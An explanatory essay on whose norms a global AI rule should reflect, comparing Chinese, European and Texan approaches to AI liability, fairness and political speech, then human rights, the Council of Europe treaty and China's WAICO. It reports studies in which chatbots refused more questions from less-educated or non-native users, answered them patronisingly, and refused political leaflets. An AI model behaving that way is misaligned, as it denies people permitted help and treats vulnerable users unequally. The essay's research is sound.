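# Whose norms should a global AI rule reflect? Moral and legal differences between countries

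## The question and the background it needs

Countries hold artificial intelligence (AI) to different norms. A norm is a shared standard for how people, firms or states ought to act, whether or not it is written into law. Norms for AI cover who is responsible when a system causes harm, what counts as fair treatment, and which rights people have against the companies and governments that build and use AI. But the same systems are sold in most of the world, so governments, companies and scholars argue over whether AI needs worldwide rules and, if it does, whose morality and law those rules should follow.

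### One chatbot in three places

Suppose a company sells one chatbot in Shenzhen, Paris and Texas. It runs on a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers in text. In each place, the chatbot tells users that a local shopkeeper, who has never been charged with a crime, went to prison for fraud. It gives worse answers to people who write the local language badly. It also refuses to write a leaflet criticising the head of government.

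The lie about the shopkeeper raises the question of who should have to make up for the harm, and on what condition. The obvious candidate is the provider, the company that develops an AI system or offers it to users. But a provider can take every reasonable precaution and still sell a model that makes up a criminal conviction. Should it pay anyway, because it profits from the product, or only if it was careless? Courts are already hearing such cases. In July 2026, Google lost a bid to end an American activist's suit over false statements by its AI, as Claims Journal reported in *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A German court has held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, and Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated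 Claims* (2026). In China, the Supreme People's Court holds providers liable only if they were at fault, as the lawyer Sofia Yablonskaya explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (2026).

The worse answers are a matter of fairness. Researchers call such problems quality-of-service harms, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines as disparities in how useful a model is to different social groups. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) tested for them by putting a short biography of an imaginary user before factual questions. Accuracy fell when the biography described someone with little schooling or weak English, and fell most when it described both. One model, Claude 3 Opus, refused nearly 11% of questions from such users, compared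 with 3.6% when there was no biography, according to *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* (MIT News, 2026). The same model also did significantly worse when the biography described a user from Iran. The models tested are several generations old, so these figures are out of date. By contrast, an audit of open models on library questions, *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), found no systematic difference in wording by race or ethnicity, although similar wording does not guarantee equally good answers.

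If the gap is real, whether it is unfair depends on whether fairness is judged by what the company intended or by what its product does. Under chapter 552 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), in force since January 2026, a developer breaks the law by building a system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and a disparate impact (a worse result for one group, whatever anyone intended) is not enough on its own to prove intent. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to take effective measures against discrimination from the choice of training data onward. They do not mention intent or say whether an uneven result counts as discrimination. The Chinese list of protected traits includes region and profession, which the Texan list lacks. Neither list is exhaustive.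 Both cover nationality or national origin, but neither includes language skill or schooling, which also mattered in the experiment.

The leaflet raises a question of human rights, which are claims that every person holds against states and others, as listed in the Universal Declaration of 1948 and the treaties that followed. A user might claim a right to seek information and to criticise those in power. In Shenzhen, the provider would reply that it is obeying the law, since the Chinese central government requires AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bars content that harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five refused between 0%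 and 2.8% of the time.

That defence is not available in Paris or Houston, but the chatbot might still decline. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems against governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of requests about countries that do not. The requests came from an Australian internet address and went to services hosted mainly in the United States, so no restrictive law applied to the person asking. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the cause was the training data, a deliberate setting or something else.

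### Three questions in one

"Whose norms should a global AI rule reflect?" runs together three questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

Whether norms differ, and by how much, is a question of fact to be answered with surveys and comparisons of law. People in all three places may well agree that the shopkeeper deserves a correction and an apology, and disagree only about the leaflet.

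Countries differ on many matters without harming anyone, and a difference becomes a problem only when one country's choice affects people elsewhere. The case for a common rule is therefore strong for military systems that could escalate a conflict faster than people can judge it, and for any model that one country builds and another uses. It is weaker in a field such as health care, where the patients are local and cultures weigh the trade-offs differently. The chatbot falls between these cases. Its provider can block political leaflets in one country and permit them in another, as social media companies have done with posts, but it cannot as easily vary the training data, which it chooses once for all countries. The Oversight Board's results also suggest that restrictions sometimes spread beyond the place where they began.

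The last question is whose norms the common rule should reflect. It is the only one of the three that involves choosing between moralities, and its importance depends on the answers to the other two. If norms differ enormously but almost nothing needs a common rule, there is little left to dispute. The same is true if much needs a common rule but people mostly agree already.

### Ethics, law and the force of a rule

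Ethics concerns how people ought to act, and law concerns the rules an authority has set. The two overlap only partly. In the experiment with user biographies, Claude 3 Opus sometimes answered less-educated users in a mocking or patronising tone, which most people would call wrong but few would expect a court to punish. Texas requires its public agencies to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, even when any reasonable person would have noticed. Omitting the notice in such a case breaks the law, but it is hard to see what would be morally wrong with it.

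Rules also differ in legal force. Binding law creates duties that a court or authority can enforce. Under China's Measures, for example, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction and, if the provider refuses, suspend the service. The Texas chapter is also binding, but only the attorney general can enforce it, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation. Penalties run up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot fix. An immigrant in Houston who received worse answers could file a complaint under the chapter but could not sue under it.

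Soft law, such as a declaration or guideline, creates no enforceable duty. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 are soft law, and they call for respect for privacy, dignity, freedom and rights in terms that a European document might also use. The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which give companies a responsibility to respect human rights, are also soft law. Soft law can shape conduct, and it sometimes grows into binding law. But endorsing the same declaration does not commit two governments to the same obligations, and much of the apparent worldwide agreement on AI is agreement on soft law.

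### Two kinds of relativism

Even if norms differ between countries, that alone does not show that no country's norms are better than another's, or that any global rule would be an imposition. Both claims may be true, but they need further argument.

Descriptive relativism is the claim that moral beliefs differ between societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, last revised June 2026) takes as standard a stronger version, in which the disagreements are deep, widespread and much more significant than the agreements. Normative relativism is the claim that no society's moral beliefs are more correct than another's. Philosophers mostly call this claim metaethical relativism and use "normative relativism" for a rule of conduct. Wong's *Moral relativism* (1998) states that rule as the doctrine that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have adopted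 a different morality. The rule is better called a duty of tolerance.

The American Anthropological Association combined the two claims in a 1947 statement, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights. It wrote that values are relative to cultures and that there is no way to show that one culture's values are better than another's.

The second claim does not follow from the first, because one side of a disagreement can be mistaken. Physicians once disagreed about whether washing their hands saved patients, and one camp was wrong. Moral disputes often contain factual ones. If officials in two countries disagree about whether political leaflets lead to riots, evidence could in principle change one side's mind. Societies may also share a value but apply it under different conditions. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, describes this possibility and the relativist's reply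 that such explanations work for some disputes but not for others, such as those over eating animals or the moral status of the foetus. Even if no amount of reasoning could settle a dispute, each side might be right relative to its own society, there might be a truth that nobody can know, or moral judgments might not be true or false at all.

Careful relativists accept this. Gilbert Harman, Jesse Prinz and David Wong, among the best-known defenders of relativism, present it as the most plausible account of disagreements in which neither side has missed a fact or reasoned badly. This is a serious argument that the logical gap does not refute, but relativists still have to say which group a moral truth is relative to. People belong to a nation, a religion and a generation at once, and the norms of these can clash. If refusing the leaflet is right "for Shenzhen", does that mean for the Communist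 Party, for most residents, or for the resident who asked? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with the question of whether a dissident who rejects her society's fundamental standards is necessarily wrong.

Normative relativism also does not imply a duty of tolerance, though many people assume it does. If norms hold only for the societies that accept them, then "do not interfere" holds only for societies that accept it, and an empire whose code praises conquest does nothing wrong by its own standard. A person who believes in universal moral truths, meanwhile, can favour leaving other countries alone because they count self-government among those truths. People can therefore defend national control over AI without accepting relativism.

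### The traditions, and the trouble with "East" and "West"

Three bodies of thought come up often in comparisons of Western and Chinese AI policy. Liberal ethics starts from the individual's freedoms and rights, and requires a reason for restricting them. A liberal would therefore expect whoever withholds the leaflet to justify doing so, without requiring the user to explain why they want it.

Confucian ethics starts from a person's ties and roles, such as parent, child, official or friend, and from the conduct each role requires. A ruler, for instance, owes the people care and a good example. Wong draws a related contrast between rights-centred moralities, which stress individual autonomy, and relationship-centred ones, which stress the goods of family and community.

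The socialist strand, from Marx through the Chinese Communist Party, prioritizes the collective interest, material welfare and the leadership of the Party. The twelve official Core Socialist Values include freedom, equality and democracy alongside patriotism and harmony, though the overlap with liberalism is much greater in vocabulary than in institutions.

These differences do not divide the world neatly into East and West. Marx, whose ideas are part of China's official ideology, was German. Versions of the Golden Rule appear in the *Analects* of Confucius, Buddhist texts and the Bible. Europe and the United States understand and regulate privacy differently. Japan and South Korea share a Confucian inheritance with China but choose their governments in competitive elections, and their philosophical traditions differ from China's and from each other's. Some supposed clashes of values are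 misunderstandings. For example, Western accounts have often described China's social credit system as one score for every citizen, when it is a patchwork of separate schemes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the mistaken picture of cultures to a Mondrian painting, with its distinct blocks of colour, and the more accurate picture to an animated Jackson Pollock.

People can also mistake a government's rules for its people's culture. One Chinese model that Pan and Xu tested, a version of ChatGLM, predates the Measures of August 2023. It refused 10% of their questions, while the Chinese models released afterwards refused between 32% and 60%. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was also smaller on less sensitive topics. One early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu stress that their study cannot establish a cause. Still, the higher refusal rates followed a change in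 Chinese law that summer, with no corresponding change in Chinese culture.

### Five answers and the facts that divide them

Five views compete over what a global rule should rest on:

- International human rights should be the common minimum, which every state and company must meet whatever else it adds.
- Each state should choose its own AI norms, because authority over a territory belongs to its government and not to foreign powers or firms.
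- Norms should spread by competition, as countries and companies copy the rules that work, with no global rule at all.
- Liberal ethics is too narrow a base for a worldwide rule, which should draw as well on moralities that start from relationships.
- Countries can agree on the same rules while justifying them from different moral doctrines.

The disagreement between these positions is partly about values, but a good part of it is about facts. If ordinary people in China, France and the United States want much the same from AI, a common minimum looks less like an imposition, and the complaint that it is narrowly liberal is weaker. If people differ more within countries than between them, letting each state choose means that some citizens choose for others, and it matters a great deal whether the government represents its citizens. Agreement without shared reasons is worth having only if states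 that sign the same text then act alike. Competition is attractive as long as countries have a real choice of rules and products. But if a few American and Chinese companies already export their values through their models, having no global rule leaves the choice of norms largely to those companies.

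## The view that human rights should be the common minimum

People who want to base a global AI rule on human rights are asking for a shared minimum, not identical laws everywhere. The best argument for this view is that people sometimes need protection from their own government. The user in Shenzhen who wants a leaflet against the head of government cannot rely on national law, because the government they want to criticize writes that law. Human rights do not depend on national law, so the user, and anyone abroad who takes up the case, can use them to judge it.

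Human rights are also already widely accepted. Every member of the United Nations has ratified at least one of the main UN human rights treaties, and every member except the United States is a party to the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Donahoe and Metzger argued in 2019 for using this existing framework, pointing out that none of the many AI guidelines written by technologists, academics and activists had close to worldwide support. The London think tank Chatham House calls human rights a flexible baseline that most AI governance initiatives have overlooked.

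Courts also have decades of practice in applying these rights and have already applied them to AI. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined data from several agencies to predict who might be committing benefit fraud. The court held that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia, whose police had used facial recognition to find a man who rode the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of an imprisoned activist. Both rulings applied the European Convention, which dates from 1950 and does not mention computers. The Russian case shows the limits of such rulings, since Russia had left the court's system by then and had no intention of complying.

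The European Union holds this view. At the UN in July 2026, it called for AI grounded in international human rights law, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states that runs the European Court of Human Rights, also holds this view. The UN human rights office went further than either in 2021, when it called for a moratorium, until safeguards exist, on selling and using AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights, and for a ban on uses that cannot comply with human rights law.

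### Culture as an excuse

In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong (not David Wong, who defends relativism) examines how this view should take account of cultural differences. The paper begins with the danger that someone who wants to ignore an ethical demand can use the local culture as an excuse. They can claim that the culture lacks the value in question, for instance that people there do not care about privacy, or that it holds a conflicting value, for instance that state intervention is good.

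Human rights seem to answer both excuses, because they are supposed to hold, and to be enforceable, everywhere. But Wong objects that those who propose them for AI have neglected cultural difference, which human rights theorists have long taken seriously. The approach may therefore not apply straightforwardly outside the West. It is also philosophically incomplete, because anyone who says that rights override culture needs to explain what role culture plays, even if it plays none. Wong wants to repair the approach rather than reject it, and concludes that it has to consider cultural values for both philosophical and practical reasons.

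Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) observes that governments accused of killing or enslaving people usually deny it and seldom defend it as part of their culture. Culture matters more in disputes over other rights, though even these disputes are often about which right comes first. Most of the problems that chatbots and surveillance systems cause involve these other rights, such as privacy and political speech. Wong's worry is therefore reasonable for AI, even if it would be exaggerated for human rights in general.

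Neither excuse is very good. That a culture lacks a value is a claim of fact, and often a doubtful one. It is hard to argue that privacy means nothing in China when the country has had a comprehensive law on personal information since 2021. The claim that a culture holds a conflicting value may be true, but it does not show that the value should take priority, or that the government is reporting its citizens' values accurately.

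The philosopher Coeckelbergh (2025) takes Wong's argument further, suggesting that cultures that put more weight on community may not regard individual rights as important, which would be a deeper disagreement than interpreting them differently. Coeckelbergh also warns against using cultural difference as an excuse, and would keep human rights as one part of a broader framework that people from different cultures work out through dialogue.

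Accommodating culture also has drawbacks. The legal scholar Cao argues that exceptions for harmful cultural practices gradually weaken the principle of human rights and harm women most, since tradition is a common defence for denying women freedom and equality. One compromise is to let culture influence how a country carries out a right but not whether people have it. The European Court of Human Rights does something like this through its "margin of appreciation", the room it gives national authorities to judge local conditions. The compromise works because a court outside the government decides when the government has gone too far. No international court has that power over China or the United States, so their governments would decide for themselves whether their exceptions were justified. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, rejects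 the margin of appreciation for freedom of expression.

### Who wrote the Universal Declaration

Another objection is that human rights are Western, so a global rule based on them would impose Western morality on everyone else. Several Asian leaders made this complaint about human rights in the 1990s, in the name of "Asian values". The complaint has some basis, since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights owes a good deal to the English, American and French declarations of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and in 1948 colonial rule still kept most of Africa and much of Asia out of the United Nations.

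The drafting record is evidence against the simple complaint that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a Western document. Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the drafting commission, but its vice-chair was P. C. Chang, a Chinese scholar and diplomat, and its rapporteur was the Lebanese philosopher Charles Malik. Chang wanted a text that people could accept without sharing a religion or a metaphysics. When other delegates proposed to derive rights from God or from nature, he objected that China's large population had traditions unlike those of the Christian West, and the final text mentions neither as a source of rights. Chang also asked the drafters to put the Confucian idea of *ren* beside "reason" in Article 1. He explained *ren* as "two-man-mindedness", which roughly means an awareness of others as fellow human beings. The English version uses "conscience", which loses most of that meaning.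 Hansa Mehta of India persuaded the commission to replace "all men" with "all human beings".

Forty-eight states voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948. None voted against it, and eight abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

This is good evidence that people from outside the West shaped the text, but weaker evidence that non-Western societies agreed to it. Chang had a doctorate from Columbia University and spoke for a Nationalist government that lost mainland China the following year. Only three African states voted in favour. The two covenants that later turned the Declaration into binding law are better evidence of consent. The General Assembly adopted them in 1966, again without a vote against, when its members included dozens of former colonies. More than 170 states have since joined each covenant.

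Human rights also protect communities and peoples. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, point out that everyone has a right to take part in cultural life under Article 27 of the Declaration, and that communities have a right to preserve their heritage. The right to development, which the General Assembly declared in 1986, belongs to peoples as well as to individuals, and its strongest support has come from poorer countries. It has been more contested than cultural rights, and the United States cast the only vote against it. Human rights law is therefore broader than the Western liberalism that critics sometimes take it for. Its origin alone cannot show whether it is broad enough, because a norm that begins in one place can be right for people elsewhere.

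### What the great powers have ratified

Human rights treaties are broadly accepted, but China and the United States have each ratified only one of the two international human rights covenants. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers free expression, privacy and fair trial. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it is not bound by its terms. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health, education and a share in the benefits of science. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it.

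The chatbot's provider in Paris operates in a state with treaty duties under both covenants. The United States has a duty under the covenant on civil and political rights to protect the leaflet in Houston, though it ratified on the understanding that people could not use the covenant directly in American courts. In Shenzhen, that covenant's guarantee of free expression does not bind the state. Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, says China's AI regulation is in ongoing tension with human rights and perhaps fundamentally incompatible with them.

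Defenders can reply that a government's refusal to accept a duty does not show that its citizens lack the right. That is a fair moral point, because it would be odd if a state could abolish a claim against itself by declining to sign a treaty. They can also point to treaties that both powers have ratified, such as those against torture and racial discrimination. The racial discrimination treaty is directly relevant to AI. It defines discrimination by "purpose or effect", so a chatbot that gives worse answers to people of one national origin could count as discriminating even if nobody intended the result. But the United States attached a reservation that limits its duties over private conduct, which covers most chatbot use.

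Selective ratification weakens the legal case for this view more than the moral one. A common minimum limited to duties that China, the United States and the EU all accept in law today would contain much less than the Universal Declaration does, and it would leave out the protection of political speech that makes the view attractive.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is an attempt to turn this view into binding law. The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. China was not among them. The Council of Europe opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

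The treaty requires states to ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. It sets out principles on dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Some of its duties are more concrete. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, states must ensure that the people affected can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to a competent authority. States must also assess risks repeatedly and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

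All these duties fall on states, so the shopkeeper could not sue the chatbot's provider under the treaty. It requires accountability for harm but lets each state decide whether liability requires fault. The treaty has no court. States report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that.

The treaty's treatment of private companies is a compromise. The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must address the risks, but it may do so either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". The legal scholar Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty's scope to the setting in which states negotiated it. A text that had to suit both the United States and the EU was unlikely to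 impose the same rules on every company. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the resulting lack of clarity, which matters more because private companies develop and deploy so much of the technology.

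Opinio Juris also objects to what it calls a blanket exemption for national security. The exemption is wide, but "blanket" slightly overstates it. According to the EU's proposal to join the treaty, available on EU Monitor, a state need not apply the treaty to its national security activities, such as the work of intelligence agencies, on the understanding that they still comply with international human rights law. National defence is outside the treaty altogether. These gaps weaken the treaty where the case for human rights is strongest, because governments do much of their most intrusive surveillance in the name of security.

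The negotiators also disagreed about how openly to criticise repression. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces a December 2023 draft of the preamble, in which one option condemned the "documented and ongoing" use of AI for repressive purposes "by some States". The final preamble opposes repressive uses of AI but does not accuse any states of them.

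In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fifteen of the signatories are members of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No African state has signed, nor have India or Brazil.

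The treaty is not in force as of early December 2026. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. Even if four more states had ratified it the day after the Dutch list appeared, it could not have taken effect before February 2027. The only party to have ratified it already had its own AI Act and intends to implement the treaty through that law, so ratifying required little change. It will be harder to get states without such a law to join.

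### How much rights can settle

Even if every state did ratify, an engineer would still have to decide how a system should behave, and critics say that rights are too vague to help. Their favourite example is "dignity". Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, note that the word has several meanings, that its interpretation varies by culture, and that people sometimes use it as a mere slogan. Coeckelbergh cites their example of people appealing to dignity both for and against robots that care for the elderly. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues more generally that replacing ethics with the Universal Declaration is a shortcut that does not solve the problem.

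The usual reply is that courts have made the words more precise. Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* (2023) notes that they already interpret fairness in concrete cases. Under the settled test for restrictions on rights, a restriction must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and it must be the least intrusive means of achieving that aim. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* applies the last requirement to state intervention in AI. The test largely decides the leaflet case. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that heads of government are legitimately subject to criticism, so a state that orders a chatbot to refuse all such leaflets would fail. The shopkeeper's case is less clear, because the covenant protects reputation against unlawful attacks but doesn't specify whether a careful provider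 should pay.

Many design choices are harder still. Imagine a system like SyRI that checks 1,000 benefit claimants in each of two districts. In the first district 200 are committing fraud, and in the second 100 are. The system catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 10% of the honest claimants in both districts, so by that measure it treats them equally. But in the first district it flags 240 people, a third of whom (80) are honest, while in the second it flags 170, more than half of whom (90) are honest. An investigator who treats every flag alike will therefore be wrong more often in the second district. The agency could adjust the system until a flag was equally reliable in both, but then the districts would no longer have the same error rates. No imperfect system can equalise every measure of accuracy when the underlying rates of fraud differ.

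Both districts can appeal to the right to equal treatment, and its text does not specify which kind of equality it requires. A court can make the agency disclose the error rates, explain its choice and show that it considered less intrusive methods. That helps a person the system has wrongly flagged a good deal, but someone still has to choose between the two kinds of error, and two governments that respect human rights could choose differently.

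## The view that each state should choose its own AI norms

If two governments that respect human rights can tune the same fraud detector differently, someone has to decide whose choice counts. The Chinese government's answer is state sovereignty, a state's authority to make its own rules on its territory without outside interference. Sovereignty then becomes the norm that every country has to share. The chatbot's provider would follow Chinese law on political leaflets in Shenzhen, French and EU law in Paris, and American law in Houston. None of the three governments could object to what the chatbot does in the other two places.

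Chinese officials defend this position by appealing to values that they say all of humanity shares, including democracy and freedom. They deny only that some countries may decide what those values require of others. The position therefore does not depend on relativism.

Many developing countries agree with parts of this view. In 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and the UN General Assembly adopted it by consensus. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a bloc led by China and Russia, backed the UN's core role in AI decisions in 2025 and promised to take account of each member's domestic laws, according to GMT8 Press (2025). But the United States also supported the 2024 resolution, so backing it is weak evidence that a country accepts non-interference. A government can want data centres and a bigger say at the UN without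 sharing China's views on political speech.

### Three documents, 2023 to 2026

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023. China's UN ambassador forwarded it to the Secretary-General within a week, in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023).

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a non-binding document from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for human control of AI, privacy, testing by level of risk, and no discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. Much of it resembles EU policy, but its distinctive clauses concern relations between states. Under these clauses, anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws", and nobody should use AI to intervene in another country's internal affairs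 or social system. They also state that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and should make international rules by consensus, with full respect for differences in national policy.

The Initiative also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. It names no country, but the United States had tightened its controls on exporting AI chips to China the same week. The Initiative supports talks within the UN on a new international institution to govern AI, provided developing countries have more of a voice, so it does not oppose global rules as such.

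The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) followed in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It is mostly about what states should build together, whereas the Initiative largely sets limits on how they treat each other. Its 13 points cover clean power, data centres, shared datasets, joint laboratories and training, and include help for Global South countries to develop AI "in line with their national conditions". It makes the UN "the main channel" for closing the digital divide and supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue.

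It also calls for more agreement on technical standards, through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. This fits slightly awkwardly with national choice, because a shared standard for what counts as safe training data, for example, would settle part of the moral question before any national legislature had discussed it.

China submitted the third document, a position paper, to a UN meeting on cybersecurity in July 2026. Its main addition is "digital sovereignty", which *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents as a new principle after "cyber sovereignty", the older Chinese claim that each state governs the internet on its own territory. The ministry's *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) explains digital sovereignty as a country's right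 to choose its own path of AI development and its own AI products, and adds that no country should have to take sides. China's ambassador in Geneva had given much the same definition two weeks earlier, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). In Europe, "digital sovereignty" usually means relying less on foreign technology. The Chinese definition also protects the freedom to buy foreign technology, which suits China because it has AI models to sell.

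The position paper also objects to private companies governing in place of states, to small groups of countries governing in place of all countries, and to any country imposing its rules on others. The objection to companies has some merit, because a handful of firms write usage policies that apply to hundreds of millions of people abroad, who have no vote on them.

### Development as a right

None of the three documents contains the phrase "human rights". They refer to "rights and interests", and above all to the equal rights of countries.

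The obvious legal support for the claim to equal access is the UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development. The argument is that peoples are entitled to take part in development and benefit from it, that development increasingly depends on AI, and that most countries lack the chips, data, electricity and skills AI requires. The Declaration gives states a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to development. On this view, countries that have these resources should share them, and a country that blocks their sale is failing in that duty, not just bargaining hard. Because the Declaration is soft law, the argument is more moral than legal.

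But the Initiative also changes who holds the right. The Declaration gives it to "every human person and all peoples" and makes the human person the central subject of development, whereas the Initiative gives equal rights to countries. A resident of Shenzhen could invoke the 1986 right against the Chinese government, but could not do the same with a right that belongs to China. The Declaration also calls on states to remove obstacles to development caused by failure to respect civil and political rights. Anyone who bases the right to development on that text therefore also accepts some of the duties that non-interference was meant to exclude.

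### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On the day it published the Action Plan, China proposed an organisation to carry out this programme. A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

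*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. These are all ways to coordinate, and they do not include hearing one member's complaint against another. According to Sytnik (2026), in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a commentary in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, each member has a vote in the council, which is meant to decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The organisation deals only with civilian uses, so it does not cover the military systems for which the case for a common rule is strongest.

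Ten of the founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) are African and 12 are Asian (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The others include Russia, Serbia, Belarus, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia (Fudan University, 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*). China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (NPC Standing Committee, 2026, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*), making China the first country to ratify it. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, and Chinese officials were still working to get it running (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

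The United States and India stayed out of WAICO, and India's absence weakens any claim that the body represents the Global South. An opinion article, The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), suggests security concerns and India's alignments as possible reasons and warns that the country risks isolation. Neither Stan nor Fudan University names any EU member as having joined. But joining does not always mean taking China's side. Silva (2026), in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, calls Brazil's membership a hedge, and Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe's treaty, which is based on human rights.

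WAICO is hard to reconcile with the demand that the UN be the main channel, because it operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Only a month before the launch, the Chinese government had urged countries, in a white paper on global governance, to uphold the UN-centred system "instead of reinventing the wheel". When a reporter asked how WAICO relates to the UN, the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson replied that China was committed to governing AI under the UN framework (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). That does not explain why a separate body was necessary. UN Secretary-General António Guterres did not seem to mind. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative (Xinhua, *Mankind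 creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

### Harmony, a shared future and older Chinese thought

Chinese officials justify all this by appealing to a "community with a shared future", the idea that countries' fates are now so closely connected that they should develop together and stop trying to remake one another. The phrase is recent. Hu Jintao used it in 2012, Xi made it central to Chinese diplomacy, and the legislature added it to the constitution in 2018. But *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, has a chapter on the idea's "Deep Roots in History and Cultural Traditions".

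"Harmony without uniformity" is much older, dating to the *Analects*, where Confucius says that the exemplary person seeks harmony and not sameness, while the petty person does the reverse. Chinese diplomats apply this to states, which they say can cooperate without adopting the same institutions. The phrase does not appear in the Initiative, the Action Plan or the position paper, but Xi called for "mutual learning between civilizations" in his speech at the 2026 conference. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's leaders likewise cite "respect for diverse civilizations" in a declaration on AI, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

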